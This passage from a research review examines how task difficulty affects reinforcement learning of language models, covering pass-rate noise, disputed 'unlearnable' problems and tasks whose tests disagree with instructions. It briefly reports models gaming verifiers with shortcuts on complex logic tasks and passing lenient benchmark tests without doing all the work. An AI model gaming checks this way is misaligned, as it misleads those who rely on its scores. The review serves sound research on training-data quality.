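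*Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for hard tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images. The easy set had 6,200 questions that require reading one value from a chart. The hard set had 448 questions that take several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-longest running time. Training accuracy on the easy set soon levelled off near 0.9, while on the hard set it started at about 0.2 and kept rising. Training on the hard set raised the score on the benchmark MultiChartQA from 35.2 to 41.1 and on ChartInsights from 36.4 to 40.6, while training on the easy set slightly lowered them, to 34.8 and 36.0.

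The drop on MultiChartQA after easy training is only about 8 of 2,000 questions, so it is weak evidence of harm. The gain from the hard set is large enough to take seriously, but difficulty may not be the cause. The easy questions came from the PlotQA dataset and the hard ones from CharXiv, so the charts and question styles also differed. Ten examples from the hard set produced about two thirds of the gain on each benchmark, which suggests the model did not need much training on hard questions. A better test would use easy and hard questions about the same charts.

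For code, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct separately on the easy, medium and hard parts of AceCode-87k, a set of programming problems. They repeated this with five rewards. The execution reward is the share of tests that the code passes. The other four do not run the code. They check whether the program can find code in the response (format), whether the code parses (syntax), how closely it resembles a reference solution (similarity), or how well it scores with a tool that looks for likely defects (static checking). Before training, the model's average over five benchmark scores was 71.1. These are the averages afterwards:

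| Reward | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Syntax | 72.7 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Similarity | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Static checking | 72.2 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Execution | 71.9 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

With each of the four rewards that do not run the code, training on hard tasks gave a lower average than training on easy ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on harder problems, code that looks clean or resembles the reference is more likely to be wrong. With the execution reward, the average rose slightly with difficulty. This reward gives partial credit, so rollouts can get different rewards even when none passes every test, which makes hard tasks more useful than they would be under a pass/fail reward.

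The differences are small, and each result comes from one training run. With the execution reward, training on hard tasks rather than medium ones led to only four more correct solutions on HumanEval's 164 problems. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems, the score with this reward was 30.1 after training on easy tasks and 29.1 after training on hard ones, just below the starting score of 29.7. The safest conclusion is that the effect of difficulty depends on the reward, and that a reward that does not measure correctness becomes less useful as tasks get harder.

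### Tasks at the edge of competence

Researchers can't tell how much an ordinary language model practised a skill in pretraining, when it learned from a large body of text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by pretraining 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial maths word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained copies with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations). In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

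On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the range of operations in the training problems. The model could already solve these test problems given enough attempts, so training only made it more reliable. On longer test problems, training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe these training problems as being at the model's edge of competence, because it usually failed them but solved some within 128 attempts.

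Training on problems with 11–14 operations improved results on test problems with 15 to 20. Training on 17–20 operations, where the model started with almost no successes, did not bring comparable gains, so a moderately hard training set can be better preparation for a very hard test. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many, and measuring again as it improves. Such transfer may be harder elsewhere, because their long problems use the same operations as the short ones.

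Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, looked for the edge on a finer scale. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with eight rollouts per problem and let a problem affect the model only when its number of correct rollouts fell within a chosen band. One version stayed at 3–5 correct throughout. Another began with easier problems and moved to a harder band whenever progress stalled. These are the mean test accuracies over three runs:

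| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| All problems, sorted from easy to hard before training | 65.2% |
| Only problems with 3–5 of 8 correct | 64.5% |
| Staged, after the band with 2–4 of 8 correct | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates with 1–3 of 8 correct | 64.1% |

In all three runs, the step to 2–4 correct gave the best result and the step to 1–3 correct lowered accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the staged method, because the scores for the first three methods are the best that each run reached on the test set. Even so, the gains are small, and the staged method beat simple sorting by only 0.7 points.

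Every group in the last band is mixed, so a missing learning signal can't explain the drop. Li and colleagues did not compare test scores with a run that continued training in the 2–4 band for those 100 updates, so some of the drop may come from training past the best point.

### What nearly impossible tasks can teach

Training on tasks that the model never solves mainly wastes compute. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) tested this on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and found little or no improvement.

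Tasks that a model very rarely solves carry a different risk, because its successes may be lucky guesses. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a problem, a model reasons its way to the answer once and guesses it correctly 20 times. A verifier that checks only the answer then gives 20 of its 21 rewards to guesses. If the model had reasoned its way to the answer 500 times and guessed it correctly 20 times, guesses would get only 4% of the rewards. GRPO makes this worse by giving rare successes a large advantage.

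*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found signs of this problem in Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Problems counted as easy if the starting model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it failed all eight, and medium otherwise. The study aimed to exclude problems on which every attempt always got the same reward, so "hard" meant rarely solved, not unsolvable. Medium problems gave the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. In one comparison, training on hard problems alone gave an average of 30.9 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 36.7 for the full dataset. The hard subset was smaller, which may account for some of that gap. But training on the easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset, which differed only by including the hard problems, so the smaller size of the hard subset can't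 explain that result.

The study also trained models on one problem at a time, using ten problems at each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems helped too, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below the starting model's level. The model could reach a high reward on a hard problem only by moving much further from its starting behaviour. One rewarded response to a geometry problem consisted of the correct answer, "40", with no reasoning. Some of the other harmful problems had answer keys that did not match the question, so difficulty was not their only fault.

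Hard problems became more useful when the researchers rewrote them. They replaced a number in the question with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked the model to work backwards. For example, "How much do 36 eggs cost at $0.50 each?" could become "How many eggs at $0.50 each cost $18?" Training on the rewritten problems gave an average score of 36.9, about the same as training on the full dataset. Each original problem could produce several new ones, so the gain may come partly from having more data. Even so, the model could evidently learn something from the hard problems when they were put in an easier form.

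Models also seem to cheat more on more complex tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that RLVR-trained models, including GPT-5, took more shortcuts as logic tasks became more complex. That experiment varied the difficulty of the test tasks, so it does not show that training on hard tasks causes models to take shortcuts.

Models can sometimes learn tasks that they never solve at the start of training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models learned to solve some coding problems of this kind, but that this could take hundreds or thousands of training steps per problem. The most promising methods included a warm-up phase with partial credit, which gives the model something to improve on before its first full success.

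### Can easy tasks prepare a model for hard ones?

If skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, a developer may not need to train on the hard ones. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, using Qwen2.5 models and the MATH dataset, whose problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. They trained one copy of each model on levels 1 to 3 and another on all five levels.

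| Model size | Accuracy after levels 1–3 | Accuracy after levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3B | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5B model did better even on the hard problems when it trained without them. Leaving them out raised its score from 24.9% to 29.0% on level 4 and from 12.5% to 14.9% on level 5. Training on a random sample of all five levels, with the same number of problems as the easier set, gave worse results than either the easier set or the full set, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement. Results for the 3B model were mixed, with its level 4 score rising from 36.7% to 38.1% without the hard problems but its level 1 score falling from 75.8% to 70.9%.

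Training on GSM8K, an easier dataset, also transferred to MATH for the two larger models. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5B model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K and about 39% after training on either version of MATH. The 3B model scored 54.1% after GSM8K and 51.2% after full MATH training. But the 0.5B model scored 16.3% after GSM8K and 20.2% after full MATH training, so the smallest model seems to have needed practice on the target problems.

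Yadav and colleagues attribute these results to a "capacity boundary", a level of reasoning that small models can't reach, but their experiments don't establish this. The two larger models often reached the length limit before answering level 5 problems, and a longer limit or more rollouts per problem might have produced more successes.

Training on easy tasks can prepare a model for hard ones only if both need the same skills. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates a case where the skills differ, using problems that each consist of a series of decisions. The easy problems contained only easy decisions, while each hard problem also contained four difficult ones that never appeared in the easy problems. GRPO reached 99.1% on the easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on the hard ones. When the learner also received imperfect hints and kept only the guided attempts that passed the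 verifier, it reached 99.5% on the hard problems. An average of 7.4 guided successes per run was enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are arranged by how often the model succeeded on the harder tasks.

| Success on the harder tasks | Study | Effect of training on them |
|---|---|---|
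| Mixed groups in 30–40% of updates | Pikus and colleagues, GSM8K | Largest gains |
| 2–4 of 8 attempts | Li and colleagues | Highest accuracy |
| About 20% of attempts at the start | *Chart-RL* | Gains of 4 to 6 points |
| 1–3 of 8 attempts | Li and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points |
| None of 8 attempts, but occasional successes | *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Smallest gains, with harm from some problems |
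| None of 64 attempts | *Cog-DRIFT* | Little or no gain |
| Almost none in 128 attempts | Zhang, Neubig and Yue | No comparable gain |

The boundary between useful and harmful tasks is not sharp. Training helped in *Chart-RL*, where the model started with a 20% success rate, but Li and colleagues found that training on tasks the model solved in 1–3 of eight attempts, a range that includes 20%, lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that the 20% was an average over the whole chart dataset, which could include many questions the model never solved and others it solved half the time.

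The computing budget also affects which tasks are too hard. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models, with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, on a puzzle in which the right action was sometimes rare. In each run, the model either learned the action everywhere or did not learn it at all. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which the action succeeded at least once, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. If the action succeeds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a run with 1,000 groups of eight attempts would have about 8 such groups on average, and a run with 10,000 groups would have about 80. A task that is too hard to learn in a short run could therefore be learnable in a longer one.

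The figure of 35 depends on the learning rate and the model, so it does not apply directly to large language models. The all-or-nothing pattern matters more, because it means that the result of a single training run on very hard tasks may be a poor predictor of the next run's result.

Training may also fail on hard tasks because the groups of rollouts are too small, as *CoScale-RL* (2026) suggests. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that extra rollouts helped when the training set was hard but could lower pass@k when it was easy. It attributes the drop to the policy perfecting familiar problems without getting better at the others.

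The length limit on each response also affects how many problems count as hard. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. The model and the problems were the same, so many of the "hard" problems had only required longer responses.

Which tasks count as hard also depends on the model's strength. A stronger model stops learning from easy tasks sooner, which is consistent with the wide gap between easy and hard subsets for Qwen3-14B and the narrow one for Llama-3.1-8B. Pretraining data also matters. Zhang, Neubig and Yue set maths problems in a new kind of story and found that GRPO could teach the model to solve them if 1% of its pretraining data used that setting, even in very simple problems, but not if 0.1% or less did. Yadav and colleagues expect hard tasks to be more useful for models with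 70 billion parameters or more, but they tested no model larger than 3 billion.

Even a well-chosen band of difficulty may leave out something useful. *Table-r1* (2025) classed questions about tables as easy if a 7-billion-parameter model's code gave the right answer, medium if it gave a wrong answer and hard if it failed to run. Training on any one of these sets did worse than training on a random mixture of all three, which reached 76.5% accuracy. Easy and medium questions together reached 75.5%. The hard questions therefore added at most one point, and leaving them out to save computing time would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

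## How reliably can a task's difficulty be measured?

A trainer can only estimate a task's pass rate, and therefore its difficulty, by running the model on the task and counting successes. With 8 or 16 rollouts per task, the estimate is often far from the true value, and a task near a cut-off can fall on the other side of it when the trainer measures again.

### Sampling error

Suppose a policy passes a task 10% of the time and a trainer runs eight rollouts. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution:

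| Passes out of 8 | Estimated pass rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 3 or more | 0.375 or higher | 4% |

When a task's pass rate p is estimated from N rollouts, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For a pass rate of 0.1 and 8 rollouts, it is 0.106, slightly more than the pass rate itself. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 900 rollouts.

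If a trainer estimates pass rates from 8 rollouts and drops every task with an estimate below 0.1, a task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.1 has a 43% chance of being dropped, and two separate measurements of it lead to opposite decisions 49% of the time. Extra rollouts can't make the decision reliable for that task, but they do narrow the range of tasks in doubt. A task with a true pass rate of 0.2 is dropped 17% of the time with 8 rollouts, 9% with 32 and less than 1% with 128.

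Eight failures in a row are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because a policy that passes the task 31% of the time will still fail all eight attempts about one time in twenty. *MagicBeanStalk* notes that, for its own labels, zero successes in eight attempts don't establish inability and eight successes don't establish mastery.

Errors of this size occur in real training. In *DARE*, two independent sets of rollouts from the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B policy gave pass rates that differed by about 0.17.

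### The dispute over "unlearnable" problems

This noise matters for a claim about the limits of RLVR. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on maths problems with GRPO and studied the hard problems, those the starting model solved less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that got the same label in every run. The table gives shares of the hard problems.

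| Label | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No reward in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The columns add up to between 78% and 91%. The remaining problems presumably looked learnable in one run and unlearnable in another.

Chen and colleagues then tried to make the unlearnable problems learnable, mostly with the 0.5B model, but nothing they tried closed the gap with the learnable problems. They guaranteed each problem one correct rollout in every group of eight, reusing stored ones when necessary. They trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64, relaxed the clipping, removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and fine-tuned on correct solutions from a 7B model. They also added similar problems and simpler subproblems.

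Chen and colleagues base their explanation on each problem's gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make its correct rollouts more likely. If two problems have similar gradients, practice on one should help with the other. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little in common with those of other problems, or with each other. GPT-5-mini also tended to give low grades to the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems. In one low-scoring response to a problem about babysitting wages, the model reached the right total of $132 by multiplying a wrong subtotal of $44 by three. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model represents such problems in a flawed way that RLVR can hardly repair.

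One weakness is that the problems were grouped by their final accuracy. A group chosen for low final accuracy is bound to show little improvement in the runs used to choose it, so the test is whether the model also learns the same problems slowly in new runs.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues ran that test in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 problems from MATH, keeping the published labels for 156 unlearnable, 159 learnable and 586 easy problems. On average over the five runs, reward rose by 3.3 percentage points per 100 steps on the unlearnable problems, 11.0 on the learnable ones and 36.7 on the easy ones. Reward on the unlearnable problems rose in all five runs, on average at about a third of the rate for learnable problems.

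A second measurement makes the label "unlearnable" seem even less accurate. With 256 attempts per problem before and after training, the average pass rate on the unlearnable group rose by 12 to 13 percentage points. That increase alone puts the group's average above the 10% ceiling in the original definition. It is also larger than the fitted trend implies for 120 steps, perhaps because much of the improvement came early.

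### Which problems belong in the set?

The slow learning held up better than the list of slow learners. Chakma and colleagues tested one model 128 times on every problem and found 292 with a pass rate of 10% or less. They then applied the rule that excludes problems with no reward in training, and the result depended on how they combined the five runs:

- Excluding a problem if it earned no reward in any one of the runs left 74 problems.
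- Excluding it only if it earned no reward in all five left 228.
- Using each run separately left between 145 and 150.

The first version, the published rule, removed 218 problems. Of these, 154 had earned a reward in at least one of the other runs, and the model solved 116 at least once in the 128 test attempts. Earning no reward in a training run is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

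Requiring the same label in every run changes what the label means, even if it also reduces noise. A problem with a true pass rate of 5%, clearly below the cut-off, gets the "hard" label in 93% of runs of 32 attempts each. The chance that it gets that label in every run is 68% for five runs and only 22% for twenty. With enough runs, the only problems still labeled "hard" are those the model never solves, and the no-reward rule then removes those too.

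Differences between training runs explain little of the instability in which problems count as hard. Chakma and colleagues measured the same model twice, with 32 attempts per problem, and compared the two sets of hard problems using the Jaccard index, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for sets from separately trained models. Sampling one unchanged model twice therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models.

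### How many rollouts does a label need?

Chakma and colleagues estimated the distribution of true pass rates and used it to predict how closely two measurements would agree at any budget. They fixed the predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data. The last column shows the predicted agreement as the number of problems two lists of 100 would share.

| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement | Shared problems in two lists of 100 |
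|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | – | 84 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 89 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 90 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 91 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – | 95 |

The figure of 242 rollouts per problem for 0.90 agreement is a projection beyond the range of the data. Running that many would also be impractical. Each problem came up about 6.7 times in a training run, with eight rollouts each time, so the whole run used about 53 rollouts per problem. The labels would therefore require more than four times as much sampling as the training they were meant to guide.

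Agreement also depends on how the trainer uses the rollouts. Pooling 128 rollouts into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring all four to agree gave 0.79. Adding a few rollouts can lower agreement, because successes come in whole numbers. A cut-off of 10% allows one success in 10 rollouts and still only one in 19, which makes the effective cut-off about 5%. Predicted agreement falls from 0.74 with 10 rollouts to 0.72 with 19.

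These rollout counts don't apply directly to other models or datasets. Far fewer rollouts are enough if few tasks have pass rates near the cut-off.

### What remains of the gradient explanation

Sampling noise also affects the comparison of gradients. A problem's gradient is an average over its correct rollouts, and hard problems have fewer of them. In Chakma and colleagues' data, 200 attempts produced a median of 8 correct rollouts for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. Averages over fewer rollouts are noisier, which makes two gradients look less alike even when their underlying directions match.

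Before any correction, easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as unlearnable ones were. Using exactly 11 correct rollouts for every problem reduced the ratio to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88), so part of the gap was an artefact, but a real difference seems to remain. The corrected ratio covers only the 28 of 71 unlearnable problems with enough correct rollouts, which are the easier ones. Chen and colleagues started from 1,000 attempts per problem instead of 200, so noise probably inflated their original result less.

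Unlearnable problems produced mixed groups less often than learnable ones, about 2.1 times per run compared with 3.1, but that difference is too small to explain a threefold gap in learning speed. About 22% of unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't explain the slow improvement either, because it gives rare successes more weight.

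A more promising explanation is that many correct answers came from bad reasoning, as in the babysitting example, so reinforcing them taught the model little that would work the next time. Chakma and colleagues did not save the training responses, so they couldn't check this.

Their study was also limited to one very small model and one set of problems, and it capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while the original allowed 5,120. Raising the cap during testing changed the set of hard problems no more than repeating the measurement did, but nobody has repeated the training with the higher cap. The evidence for slower learning is strong for this model, but the cause is still unknown, and the evidence doesn't justify calling any particular problem unlearnable after a few dozen attempts.

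### What this means for filtering

Many of these errors do little harm if the goal is only to build a better batch. Most mislabelled tasks lie close to the cut-off, and a task with a 9% pass rate is about as useful as one with 11%. This fits the earlier finding that removing very different sets of hard problems barely changed held-out accuracy. Dynamic sampling avoids the issue because it checks whether the current group contains both passes and failures, which doesn't require an estimate of the true pass rate.

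Permanently deleting a task after eight failures is riskier, because it discards 43% of tasks with a 10% pass rate. Running extra rollouts only on doubtful cases is a sensible precaution. Chakma and colleagues tried a rule that stops sampling once a problem is clearly on one side of the cut-off, with a minimum of 8 rollouts and a maximum of 64. Compared with a fixed 32 rollouts, the rule cut the average number of rollouts per problem to 20.3 and reduced labelling errors from 6.7% to 4.9%. Held-out accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points.

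### Labels go out of date

Even a perfectly accurate difficulty label applies only to the policy used to measure it. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tracked pass rates while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Estimates made once before training were off by an average of 0.116 early in the run and 0.151 near the end. Estimates made anew before each step were off by 0.063 and 0.049. These took about 45 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for the single round before training. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

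Another approach uses less compute by estimating difficulty from the rollouts that training already produces. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over each task's pass rate instead of a single number. If every pass rate is equally likely at first, one success in eight attempts gives an estimate of 0.2, with a 90% range from 0.04 to 0.43. The method gradually discounts old results by a fixed factor. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) argues that a fixed discount doesn't account for how much the policy has changed since those results, and instead models the pass rate as changing over time.

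These trackers start with almost no information. In the Qwen run, two of them had an average error of 0.37 early on, though both were more accurate than the labels from before training by the end. Liu and colleagues' graph-based method, which shares results between similar problems, had a larger average error over the whole run than those labels (0.183 against 0.135). However, it was much better at tracking which batches were harder, and that may be enough for choosing tasks.

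Better difficulty estimates seem to speed up learning more than they improve final accuracy. *DARE* compared several ways of finding tasks with a pass rate near 0.5, and models trained with the more accurate methods tended to learn in fewer steps. Final scores on MATH-500 ranged only from 67.9% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random selection. Having the model itself judge difficulty was one of the less accurate methods, yet it tied for the best score.

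### Measuring difficulty with other agents

Builders of agent tasks often can't test them on the policy that will later train on them, so they measure difficulty with fixed reference agents. This makes tasks comparable with each other, but the result may not apply to the policy in training. In *MagicBeanStalk*, switching models moved 32.3% of problems between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Some of these changes are probably noise, because each label came from only eight attempts.

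Agent runs are expensive, so the samples are usually even smaller. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI agents to write tasks that a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would solve in one to four of six attempts. Only 15% to 25% of the tasks qualified. Sampling error can't explain most of that shortfall, since a task with a true pass rate of 50% would qualify 87.5% of the time. Sampling error does let in some tasks that are too hard, because a task with a true pass rate of 5% would qualify 26% of the time.

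*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty using one attempt by each of two models. A terminal task was kept if the stronger model passed and the weaker one failed. Otherwise, an agent revised the task and it was tested again, for up to 50 rounds. The share of tasks that met this rule rose from 19% at first to 96% by the end. Luck may account for part of that rise. If both models pass a task half the time, it meets the rule in a quarter of rounds, so it would have a 94% chance of being kept within ten rounds even if the revisions didn't change its difficulty.

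The screened tasks were still useful. A model trained on them scored 30.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while one trained on tasks without this screening scored 17.6%. The training imitated successful attempts rather than using RLVR, and the revisions may have improved the tasks in ways unrelated to difficulty.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, are more cautious about their own screen for selecting tasks. It used five attempts per condition, so one changed outcome moves a pass rate by 20 percentage points. The result depends on the agent's tools, prompt and time limit as well as the model. Tian, Li and colleagues also warn against using the same results to select tasks and to show that the selection worked. Tasks that passed the screen partly by luck will look less suitable when measured again, so an unbiased estimate of their difficulty needs new rollouts, preferably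 from the policy that will train on them.

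## What happens when the instructions and the tests disagree?

A low pass rate can mean that a task is hard or that its tests require something that isn't in the instructions, and running more rollouts won't show which. Telling the two apart requires comparing the instructions with the tests, and large training sets contain too many tasks for people to do this by hand.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) describes an automatic way of doing this for software tasks. The method separately checks instruction clarity and alignment, which the team treats as the two parts of faithfulness. Instructions are clear if they and the files in the environment give an agent enough information to attempt what the user wants. Tests are aligned if they check what the instructions ask for and nothing else.

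### Four faulty tasks

The Qwen Team makes its tasks from pull requests, which programmers write for colleagues who already know the project. Some requirements may exist only in a conversation, a project convention or a maintainer's expectations. The paper's appendix gives four examples:

| Project | Instruction | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|
| CrossGL | "do-while loop" | Do-while loops, but also two operators that the instruction doesn't mention |
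| Neet | A "table encoding issue", with a pointer to comments in a private Slack channel | Whether large index numbers cause an integer overflow |
| PlasmaPy | An import fails when an optional library is missing | Unrelated physics calculations |
| cgbeacon2 | "Code to delete a dataset" | The exact wording of a message, including a typing error |

The usual check, which runs the tests on the code before and after the original change, doesn't catch these faults. The original change passes because it included the extra operators and the misspelled message.

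Suppose a policy writes correct deletion code in 60% of its attempts at the last task, but only one correct solution in twenty contains the typing error. The pass rate is then 3%. About 78% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, so they give GRPO no learning signal. In most of the other groups, one rollout passes and gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. About four of those seven are also correct, so the update reinforces the misspelling and discourages correct code without it.

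### An AI judge of task quality

The Qwen Team's pipeline starts with a pull request linked to an issue (a bug report or feature request). If the tests fail the before-and-after check, an agent repairs the script that runs them. The pipeline also removes later changes from the project's history and turns off network access where the task doesn't need it, because either could reveal the solution.

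A second agent then judges the task. It receives the description, the environment, the tests and, in one version, the original repair. It can also read files and run commands. It rates the instructions on a four-point scale from well defined to nearly impossible to understand, and decides whether the tests match the request, are too strict or are too lenient. The agent judges each task several times, and the results are combined by vote.

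The team compared these verdicts with labels from human annotators. The table shows percentages for precision (the share of tasks approved by the judge that annotators also approved), recall (the share of tasks approved by annotators that the judge also approved) and F1, which combines the two.

| Version of the judge | Clarity F1 | Alignment precision | Alignment recall | Alignment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
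| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 94.7 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 93.2 | 72.7 | 85.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 93.8 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 92.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and the original repair | 90.8 | 75.9 | 87.2 | 81.2 |

Alignment is harder to judge because the agent has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Even in the last version, about a quarter of the tasks the judge labeled aligned were not. That version also rejected about one in six clear instructions, although it never approved an unclear one.

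The differences between versions are less certain than they look in the table. The recall figures for alignment are consistent with a test set of only 47 well-aligned tasks. If so, the best and worst versions differ by five tasks. The evidence shows that the judge can remove many faulty tasks, but not that the tasks it approves are sound.

### Faulty tasks can look like hard ones

The Qwen Team also had an internal Qwen3-Turbo model attempt each task in SWE-ReBench, a collection of software tasks, several times. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks the model never solved than of those it often solved. The judge that assigned the quality labels may be more likely to label complicated tasks as low-quality, so part of this pattern could be due to judging errors.

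An OpenAI audit examined the 27.6% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for most of the remaining 19.1%.

Faulty tasks are a problem for any trainer who uses pass rates to find hard tasks. Suppose 10% of tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, and the policy also never passes 10% of the sound tasks. Faulty tasks then make up 53% of the tasks it never passes. A method that gives extra rollouts to unsolved tasks would use more than half of those rollouts on tasks that can't be solved.

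Faulty tasks can also look easy. In one review, OpenAI judged 27.4% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, yet it reports that the best pass rate on the full public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach 80.3%, the best model must have passed at least 28% of the tasks judged broken, even if it solved every sound one. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the request, so a model can pass without doing all the work. A filter that removes only unsolved tasks would keep the tasks that models pass this way.

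### Does removing faulty tasks improve training?

The Qwen Team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the quality filter. The model trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and on SWE-Bench Pro. Both models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

The paper presents these results as training curves and doesn't state the model's size or how large the gains are. It also doesn't report error bars or how many times the team repeated each run, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is chance. It doesn't test the two parts of the filter separately, so readers also can't tell whether clearer instructions or better-matched tests made the difference.

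The filter may have helped by removing misleading rewards, as the team argues, but it also removed many tasks that the policy never solved. That would leave more of the computing budget for tasks that produce mixed groups, which could also explain the gain. A third run that dropped the same number of unsolved tasks without judging their quality could separate these effects. The experiment is moderate evidence that filtering helps and weak evidence about why. The team's separate work on monitoring agents for cheating used a different version of Qwen-Turbo, so those results don't measure the benefit of this filter.

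### Vaguer instructions can make the same task harder

Changing the instructions can change a task's difficulty even if the job and the tests stay the same. The company Turing built Calendar Gym, an environment in which agents schedule meetings with limited access to other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave explicit calendar identifiers, but about 40% of the time when natural-language descriptions replaced the identifiers in the same tasks.

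The grading does not need to change when the instructions are reworded. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* documentation describes the verifiers as database queries that check whether the agent completed the task. Such a query can check for the right meeting on the right calendar, regardless of how the instructions refer to that calendar.

By the measures of learning signal discussed earlier, the vaguer version is the better training task. If every task had a pass rate of 90%, 57% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures, compared with 98% at a pass rate of 40%. The vaguer version would also train the policy in a useful skill, since people rarely refer to their calendars by identifier.

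That argument holds only if the description points to a single calendar. If "the team calendar" could mean either of two calendars and the verifier accepts only one, some of the failures are false negatives. The drop from 90% to 40% doesn't show how many. To find out, a developer could give people the same access as the agent and see whether they all choose the same calendar.

### When is vagueness a fault?

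The deciding question is whether the agent can obtain the missing information, or can do without it because the verifier accepts any reasonable choice.

| Missing information | Where the agent could find it | What the task builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar's identifier | In the calendars it can search | Keep the task |
| The format of an output file | In existing files of the same kind | Keep the task |
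| The user's preference between two good designs | Only by asking | Let the agent ask, or accept both designs |
| A requirement discussed in a private channel | Nowhere | Add it to the instructions |
| A misspelled message in a test | Nowhere | Correct the test |

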